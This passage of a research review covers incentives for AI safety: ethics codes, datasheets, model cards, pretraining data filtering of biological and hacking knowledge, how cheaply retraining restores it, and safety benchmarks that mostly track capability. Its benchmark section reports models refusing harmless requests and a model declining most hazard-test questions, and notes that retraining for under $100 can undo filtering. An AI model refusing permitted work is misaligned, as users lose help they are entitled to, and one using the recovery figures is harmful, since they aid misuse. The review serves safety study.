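A code of ethics is among the cheapest ways to try to influence developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had one since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested its effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers from the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and then said what they would do in eleven scenarios,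 most of them based on real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

The code of ethics made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write software to evade the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers tracked whether the students had opened the code or stayed on the page, and leaving out the two who had hardly looked at it did not change the result.

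The study can't rule out a moderate effect. In the Volkswagen scenario, a rough 95% interval for the code's effect on professionals runs from 13 percentage points fewer evaders to 24 points more. In another scenario, about taking company data home, 47 of the 56 professionals who had not seen the code made the cautious choice, so the code could not have raised that share much. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the result is weak evidence about how a code compares with no mention of ethics. McNamara and colleagues point out that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

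A side result may be more useful for designing incentives. Nineteen students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them said they would write the evasive software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the story, unlike the code of ethics, shows what happened to a company that wrote such software. Volkswagen had by then set aside about $30 billion for the affair. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers the link between their decision and a notorious case might work where general principles do not.

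### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Unlike a code, a datasheet describes one particular dataset, so someone who reads that most of the faces in it belong to white men does not have to work out how a general principle about fairness applies. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether this helps. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a sample of 171 photographs and a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". She had picked the photographs so that 71% showed men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which said that the data overrepresented white men and that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication.

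The engineers worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers and said aloud what they were thinking. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. In samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Only four of the seven raised their first problem while they had the datasheet open, and the other three did so while looking at the photographs or the shop's request.

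In individual sessions, engineers reacted differently to the same datasheet. One read most of it impatiently, saying several times that they didn't care. But this engineer became uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, and began to think beyond the immediate task. Another read the datasheet very carefully but was somewhat reassured that it existed, because this suggested that someone had already discussed the concerns. If many readers react like the second engineer, a datasheet could make people more willing to accept a questionable dataset.

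Boyd separates noticing a problem from working out its details and from deciding what to do. She could not compare the groups' decisions because too few engineers reached one while they worked. Many engineers worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered steps specifically to address them, although several suggested general remedies such as finding another dataset. Most of the other ideas concerned the shortage of women and darker-skinned people in the data. Engineers disagreed about whether the data should match the shop's customers, the national population or an equal split. One planned to darken the skin in existing photographs automatically, an idea that another considered and rejected.

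In interviews after the task, Boyd began with general questions and then asked directly about ethical or legal issues. By the end, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one. The exception was the only engineer who received a datasheet and didn't read it. Most of those without a datasheet evidently knew enough to see a problem but had not thought about it during the task. The engineers may have been unusually alert to such problems, since the sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news.

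A timely reminder might help if the problem is a lack of attention. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built a tool called DocML to provide such reminders. It appears beside the code while a data scientist works, lists and explains the sections that a model card should have, and points out empty sections when the user exports the card. The researchers randomly divided 16 people who had shared a model before into two groups of eight. Both groups first learned about model cards, but only one had the tool. Each person then spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, building another, and correcting and extending an incomplete card.

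Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, and nobody in the other group did. They noted, for instance, that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and because of a technical fault, one of the three received the tool only at the end of the second task. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, and the group with DocML corrected 9 out of a possible 24, compared with 10 for the group without it. Bhat and colleagues caution that a laboratory is a poor place to study nudges, since everyone there has just heard about model cards. Outside the laboratory, people may ignore a prompt they have seen many times.

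Stating in a model card that a model uses race improves the card but doesn't change the model. It may still be worthwhile, because a colleague or customer who reads the card can object. That requires a reader who cares and has some power over the developer.

### Whether a better document pays

Developers would need less persuasion to document their models well if doing so brought them more users. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tried to measure this effect on Hugging Face. They selected 42 popular models whose model cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of roughly 600 words for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card. For comparison, they randomly chose 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before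 and after the new cards were added, and subtracted the trend among the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, with different results. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Chance explains the difference at least as well as the researchers' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, in the three weeks after each upload, and it should have affected the comparison models too. The researchers also do not describe the choice of which models got new cards as random, and they call for larger randomised studies.

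More recent data are consistent with a reward but don't prove one. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer model cards with more code examples and links. The study was observational, so better cards could make models popular, or popularity could lead to better cards, since developers whose models already have thousands of users have good reason to improve them. Large companies can also afford to build good models and hire good writers, which could explain both.

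Even a firmly established reward would encourage developers to document their work, but not to make it safer. Code examples help people use a model, whatever it does. If a clear model card raises downloads by a quarter, it might do the same for a model that produces sexual images of real people.

### How far the results agree

The studies differ so much in design that their results are hard to set side by side.

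| Study | Who took part | What the researchers varied | What was at stake | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | 338 online volunteers | Maximum risk of a setback | A £2 prize | Moves in a game |
| McNamara and colleagues | 63 students, 105 professionals | ACM code, or general words about ethics | Nothing that depended on the answers | Stated intentions |
| Boyd | 23 engineers | Datasheet or none | Nothing that depended on the plan | Problems and plans spoken aloud |
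| Bhat and colleagues | 16 people who had shared models | Prompts or none | Nothing that depended on the card | Text of model cards |
| Liang and colleagues | Users of 134 models | New card or none | The users' own projects | Downloads |

The experiments in the first two rows differ too much to show that people respond to a rival's conduct but not to a written code. A rival's unsafe move could lose the other player a £2 prize, whereas programmers had nothing to gain by following the code or to lose by ignoring it. The rival's influence was also found in an exploratory search, while the code was found to have no effect in a planned test that could have missed a moderate one. A better experiment would test both in the same race by showing the code to half of the pairs and keeping the prize unchanged.

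Another reading fits more of the evidence, which is that some people build something dangerous because they do not notice the danger, while others notice it and go ahead. Datasheets and prompts can help only the first group. The results of Boyd and of Bhat and colleagues suggest that they do help a little, though neither result is statistically secure. In the race, the dangerous option was labelled UNSAFE and every player had passed a test of understanding, yet people still chose it in more than half of all rounds. Players like these need a different payoff, because they already know about the danger. This reading would also explain why the professional society's code had so little effect in the Volkswagen scenario, since programmers already know that cheating on a test is wrong. It is a guess based on separate studies, however, and no single experiment has tested it.

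These experiments do not fully test norms, because a norm depends on people who approve or criticise. The programmers filled in a questionnaire that no colleague would read, and the players in the race were anonymous and could not talk to each other. A text may have no effect when nobody enforces it, but a substantial effect in a workplace where a manager asks about it or at a conference where reviewers read the answers to a checklist.

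The experiments also provide only weak evidence that incentives change what developers build. Intentions and spoken plans are closer to promises than to actions, and DocML affected only documents. The downloads measure only the use of ordinary models. The race comes closest to a choice about building, since players gave up speed or accepted danger with money at stake, but they chose only between two buttons, with no dataset involved. Boyd's engineers did work with a dataset, but they had no budget or deadline, so they gave up nothing by proposing to collect more varied photographs. In a company, collecting them would have taken money and time, and a manager might have refused.

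## Tests of what removing dangerous training data costs and achieves

To measure what a developer gives up by choosing a safer dataset, researchers can train the same model twice, with and without the hazardous documents, and compare the results. This comparison helps in setting incentives because a reward has to cover what the developer gives up. A developer is easier to persuade when the filter is cheap and the filtered model remains useful to customers. Anyone who pays for filtering also wants its effect to last. If a stranger can restore the missing knowledge to an open-weight model for less than $100, filtering may achieve only a short delay.

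### Filtering text about biology

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed public comparison for language models. The researchers work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and Oxford University. As a stand-in for real weapons instructions, they chose published science about viruses and laboratory techniques that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. An existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, tests this knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Their method had four steps.

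1. A language model drew up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training text, went straight into the dataset.
3. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous material. The researchers removed those above a threshold.
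4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared them with an identical model that had learned from the unfiltered text.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For their most strictly filtered model, they skipped the third step and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training text and 9.36% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. For a milder version, they used the small model to check documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of them.

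Running the small model took 0.83% as much computing as training the large one. The computing needed to read documents depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so a developer who trained a model ten times larger on the same text would use only about 0.08% extra. This figure leaves out staff time and the experts who labelled examples. It also leaves out the WMDP documents and questions, which cost their makers over $200,000, and the chips that CoreWeave, a computing company, donated for developing the filters. Developers who copy the method now get all of that free, so the research has already reduced what they need to spend on safety.

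Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model judges each answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, worked better than filtering. The researchers found no loss from filtering in common sense, reading comprehension or subjects unrelated to biology.

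Filtering's clearest advantage was durability. Outsiders usually need only a few hundred steps of retraining to remove safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. The filtered models still had less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Even harmless retraining on encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but left the effect of filtering intact. This matters commercially because businesses routinely adapt models to their own documents.

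O'Brien and colleagues state several limits. Their models were small, weaker than other open models of similar size, and not trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything, and a better attack might recover more than theirs did. Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone supplies to it, and no defence they tested withstood every combination of attacks. A further weakness is that the filter's vocabulary came from the same project as the benchmark, so the filter may work less well on hazards that the benchmark's makers did not think of.

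Filtering does not suit every kind of harm. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. If so, a developer would still have to pay for refusal training even with the best possible filter.

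### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Later the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of finding it. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

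When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check, the filter used more computing but did not improve, and the score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI had written, differed too much from real ones.

The chosen filter reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because random guessing gives 25% and the filter removed a third of the 8.7 points above that. The model lost only about three correct answers in a hundred, and its score was low even without the filter. The model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, computer code, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

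O'Brien and colleagues probably achieved a larger effect because they filtered more aggressively. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they detected no loss of useful abilities, and they report that overly aggressive filters mainly damage the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Both experiments therefore made models somewhat safer with little loss of useful ability, but a developer who wants to remove most of the hazardous knowledge may have to give up some useful scientific knowledge too. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the removed knowledge.

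### Models of genomes and proteins

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from sentences. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are smaller than the leading language models. Developers typically publish the weights, so they can't rely on screening users' requests, and a few have filtered the training data instead.

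In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a genome model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's makers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. In two cases, after less than an hour of retraining on a single specialised chip, the model predicted the genome of a virus species it had not been trained on as well as it predicted harmless DNA. This worked only when the retraining data came from close relatives of that species. When the target virus belonged to a different genus, the level of classification above species, much longer retraining improved predictions modestly in one family of viruses and not at all in another.

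Evo 2 contained some relevant information before any retraining. Its internal signals predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. But those predictions were poor, with a correlation of about 0.16 between predicted and measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues do not claim that the model is a real threat today, and they stress that they tested only one model. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the filter had achieved.

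In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering hardly changed how well the models predicted the sequences of other proteins, but it made them worse at predicting viral ones, and the gap grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

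In models with 650 million parameters, excluding only viruses that infect humans had nearly two-thirds of the strictest filter's effect on predicting viral sequences. This narrower filter removed about one database entry in a thousand, compared with one in twenty for the strictest filter. However, most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

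Retraining then restored nearly all of the lost ability at every model size. Larger models cost more to retrain, but computing for the largest still cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and caution that their scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### Why the results differ, and what changes with size

The language and biology results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after training. Wei, Maiwald and their colleagues asked whether someone determined could undo filtering at all. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, so computing is a weak barrier in both fields.

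Data may be a stronger barrier, at least for language models. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, but good text on a hazardous subject is harder to obtain because an expert has to find and check it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, although they concede that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

How quickly a model recovers removed knowledge may also depend on the kind of knowledge. Related viruses have similar genomes, so a model that learns some of them can partly predict others, but a laboratory fact often can't be deduced from related facts. This difference is a plausible explanation for Evo 2's quick recovery, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the protein models mostly failed to apply what they had learned about one viral family to another.

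Larger models seem to lose more when a developer filters their data, since they would have learned more from the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues found this in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio found a similar pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters, using a related technique. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody has published a controlled comparison at their scale.

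A more capable model can also do more with hazardous text that a user gives it or that it finds online. In 2025, O'Brien's team reasoned that this mattered little, because anyone who could find such text could read it themselves. O'Brien (2026) withdraws that argument in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He writes that he knows how to program and still gets enormous help from AI coding agents. He now worries that his paper made filtering look too good, and he calls filtering insufficient for open-weight models, whose users can retrain them or give them the missing material. Filtering may therefore protect the public less even as it gets better at keeping knowledge out of models.

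### Who filters, and why

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they depend on what its developer discloses. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Maiwald and colleagues count Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models with filtered data. Somewhat more detail is available for the following cases.

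| Model or dataset | What the developer removed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGenome, used for the Evo models | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Poor predictions for human viruses |
| ESM3-open, a protein model | A large set of viral proteins | Worse on viral proteins, little change elsewhere |
| OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | No precise figures |
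| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Material related to hacking | 81.0% on its own hacking test, against 90.5% unfiltered |

Developers give brief reasons for removing dangerous data. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenGenome's makers wanted to reduce biosecurity risks. OpenAI said in its model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that it wanted to improve the model's safety and that it reused an existing filter. Anthropic's researchers cite the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to limit such risks, as a reason for their experiment.

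Moonshot, a Chinese company, made the costliest choice in the table, because skill at finding flaws in software is close to the programming skill that customers pay for. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026 that the company had removed hacking material while keeping general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company removed the material from a late stage of training and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

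According to Moonshot's figures, which nobody has independently verified, the filtered model fails twice as often as the unfiltered version but still succeeds on four tasks out of five and outperforms its predecessor. O'Brien considers the results weak and says one could plausibly accuse the company of safetywashing, since headlines reported the restriction without these details. Other forum users disputed this. One doubted that companies that advertise filtering release their best models openly, and another had seen hardly any developers of open models promote filtering.

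None of these developers says that anyone paid it to filter its training data. Customers would struggle to reward filtering because they cannot see it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep their training data secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. Donors and governments have instead helped pay for the public research by supplying computers and staff. That support produced a method and evidence about its limits, but it is not clear that it changed any commercial model. OpenAI announced its filtered model the same month *Deep Ignorance* appeared.

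Regulation may explain how Moonshot trained its model. In the week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. That draft probably came too late to determine how the company trained such a large model, though Moonshot may have expected something like it. Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned of lasting and irreversible misuse of open models' hacking skills, according to *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder's article on Moonshot's previous model.

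Few paying customers need a model that knows how to enhance a virus, so removing that knowledge loses developers little revenue, which helps to explain why they began with biology. But leaving the data in would have cost even less, so the makers of biological models must have had another reason to remove it, most plausibly a shared norm among biologists. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a 2025 meeting, held 50 years after the Asilomar conference where scientists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering. The first Evo model was already public by then, so the endorsement did not cause its makers to filter its training data, but both may reflect the same norm. Fear of future regulation would also explain the developers' choices, and we can't distinguish the two motives from their short statements.

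Filtering costs much more for a company that wants to sell hazardous knowledge to some customers, such as vetted vaccine laboratories, and withhold it from others, because the company would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this prohibitively expensive for the largest models and describes an alternative called GRAM. During training, the model stores its knowledge of each hazardous subject in a separate module, which the developer can later delete. With four subjects, one training run yields sixteen possible versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model that it sells and is unsure whether it ever will. If GRAM works at full scale, it would remove one of the main commercial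 objections to filtering without anyone having to offer a reward.

### Restricting the data at its source

If filtering is voluntary, a developer can refuse and train on all the data, and others can later train a filtered model on the data that was removed. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling access to the data instead. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The higher levels cover data that link viruses to increasingly dangerous properties, up to data on variants with enhanced potential to cause a human pandemic.

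Controls become stricter with each level. At Level 1, the holder of the data would manage and record access. At Level 2, researchers would have to prove their identity, and at Level 3 they would also need approval for their project. At the top two levels, they would work inside a secure computing system where they could analyse the data but not remove it. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. If the US Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that funding agencies start with their own rules. This would in effect make ordinary research grants conditional, but it would not cover privately funded laboratories.

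These controls could burden legitimate research, as Bloomfield and colleagues largely concede. Open data speeds up discovery. Committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer requests, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that they can hardly appeal. Secure computing systems are expensive, particularly with enough chips to train AI, and small laboratories could not afford to build them. The proposal therefore includes deadlines, a right of appeal, public money for a shared system, and an exemption for pathogens that are causing a major outbreak. These measures would reduce the burden if governments paid for them and kept to the deadlines, but the new controls might still become slow, since the existing committees were not designed to be slow either.

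A virologist would also lose weeks of work, while everyone would share the reduction in risk. Virologists therefore have a reason to resist the rules even if society gains from them, much as developers who bear only part of the harm have a reason to spend too little on safety.

How much society would gain is uncertain. The rules would apply only to new data, so anyone could still download the viral sequences that are already public. Other countries would also need to adopt the rules, because data crosses borders easily. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data on a particular kind of virus to become good at predicting it, and they say they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise from less. Maiwald and colleagues' results support this assumption, although Maiwald is an author of both papers. Wei and colleagues found evidence against it in signs that Evo 2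 had some ability to predict mutations in human viruses without having trained on those viruses. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest for new laboratory measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous, which are expensive to produce and which few people need. It is weakest for ordinary sequences, because most are already public and many scientists use them.

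## Safety benchmarks as rewards for developers

Customers can't see whether a company filtered its training data, but they can compare published test scores. Benchmarks therefore give outsiders a way to reward safety. Researchers gain citations when others adopt their tests, developers quote high scores when they announce a model, and buyers and funders use the scores to decide how to spend their money. Few buyers check the scores, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that people commonly rely on the developer's own results, partly because this takes no computing. Scores can also have legal consequences, since the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risks.

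All this gives developers a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way. If the easiest way is to train a larger model, which they wanted to do anyway, the benchmark rewards them for something other than safety.

### How closely safety scores follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a three-step statistical test for this problem. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

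1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of all the variation. Llama-3 scored 1.10 with 8 billion parameters and 4.58 with 70 billion.
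3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability, and calculated how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% when the rankings are identical, around zero when they are unrelated, and −100% when one reverses the other. With four models, swapping the middle two gives a correlation of 80%. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on two rival college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

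In these examples from their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
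| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Lack of social bias | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks that people use to get past refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Lack of social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

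Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated closely with capability, so a developer can expect to do better on these simply by training a larger model. Larger models get worse safety scores on WMDP because they know more about dangerous subjects as well as harmless ones, so a developer has to do something specific to raise the score. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

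### A better score without better safety

The benchmarks for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how a score can mislead. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. For a model that is equally confident about every answer, it simplifies to

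(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose a small model is 60% confident in each answer and gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A larger model is 90% confident and gets 80% right, so it is overconfident, but it scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The larger model has the better (lower) score although it is less well calibrated. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

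They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that designers build tests on which extra capability doesn't help. They also ask companies not to claim a gain in safety unless it exceeds what extra capability would have brought.

They don't expect norms about the proper use of a benchmark to be enough. BBQ's makers included questions with clear answers only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind presented its results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. In image recognition research, early measures of robustness accounted for a model's general ability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that did not. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a norm is weak when nobody enforces it and breaking it improves a developer's score.

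### When capability is itself a safety property

One objection is that some capabilities do make a model safer. If a medical chatbot makes fewer mistakes because it knows more, fewer patients come to harm, whether the developer calls the improvement safety or capability. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, and that a benchmark can measure a real safety property even if its scores rise with capability. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway.

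This answer is persuasive as advice to funders, since customers already pay for more capable models. It matters less to a hospital choosing a chatbot, which needs to know how often the model is wrong, whatever the cause. A gain in one safety property also does not mean that overall risk has fallen, because the increase in capability that produced it may also help people misuse the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge worse than the much older GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

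The correlations may also not be causal, because companies that can afford to train large models can usually afford more safety training too, and this alone could make safety scores rise with model size. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can still be useful for comparing two safety techniques on the same model, as Ren and colleagues say of the Brier score.

### Tests of the tests since 2024

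The largest follow-up supports part of the original result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the models' scores barely differed or because the answer format distorted the results, and grouped the rest by what their makers said they measured. Benchmarks of general ability ranked the models in much the same order whether they were supposed to test knowledge or reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked them differently, especially those for bias, refusals and the detection of unsafe content. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with general ability than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points.

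The choice of score matters because a developer could improve its result on BBQ, a bias benchmark, by making its model better at reading comprehension. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to benchmarks of reasoning than to other benchmarks of bias.

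They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of −42% between the two kinds of safety score). If customers or regulators reward only the refusal of harmful requests, a developer can raise its score by making the model refuse almost everything. Publishing both scores makes this harder. Refusals complicate the WMDP results too, because Desai and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only that it refuses to share it, and refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model.

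They reached the same main findings for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones. But they warn that disagreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any benchmark is badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated things.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though the program cannot tell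 safe records from unsafe ones.

The correlation between R-Judge scores and capability depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 71% with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, when they gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, but only 16% when they counted just the safe records. The correlation for safe records had been 85% with their first nine models, which shows how unreliable small samples can be. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 models, but the individual percentages in their study are probably less reliable than the general pattern.

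Safety rankings also differed between the agent benchmarks. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. A weak model may do well on AgentHarm partly because it fails at the task. A company that wants to advertise its model as safe can choose the benchmark on which the model does best.

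### What developers report

A benchmark can make developers compete only if several of them publish results on it. Almost all leading developers publish results on benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but they mostly do not for safety. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, has a table of seven prominent models' results on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour, and most of the entries are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the nine, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

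Desai and colleagues made a similar count for 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, looking only for benchmarks in their own sample. Eight of the releases reported a version of MMLU, but only four reported any of the 39 safety benchmarks. Three of those four reported BBQ accuracy, two of them as their only test of bias. So the bias score that developers most often publish partly measures reasoning. The fourth release, Grok 4.1, reported results on sycophancy and WMDP.

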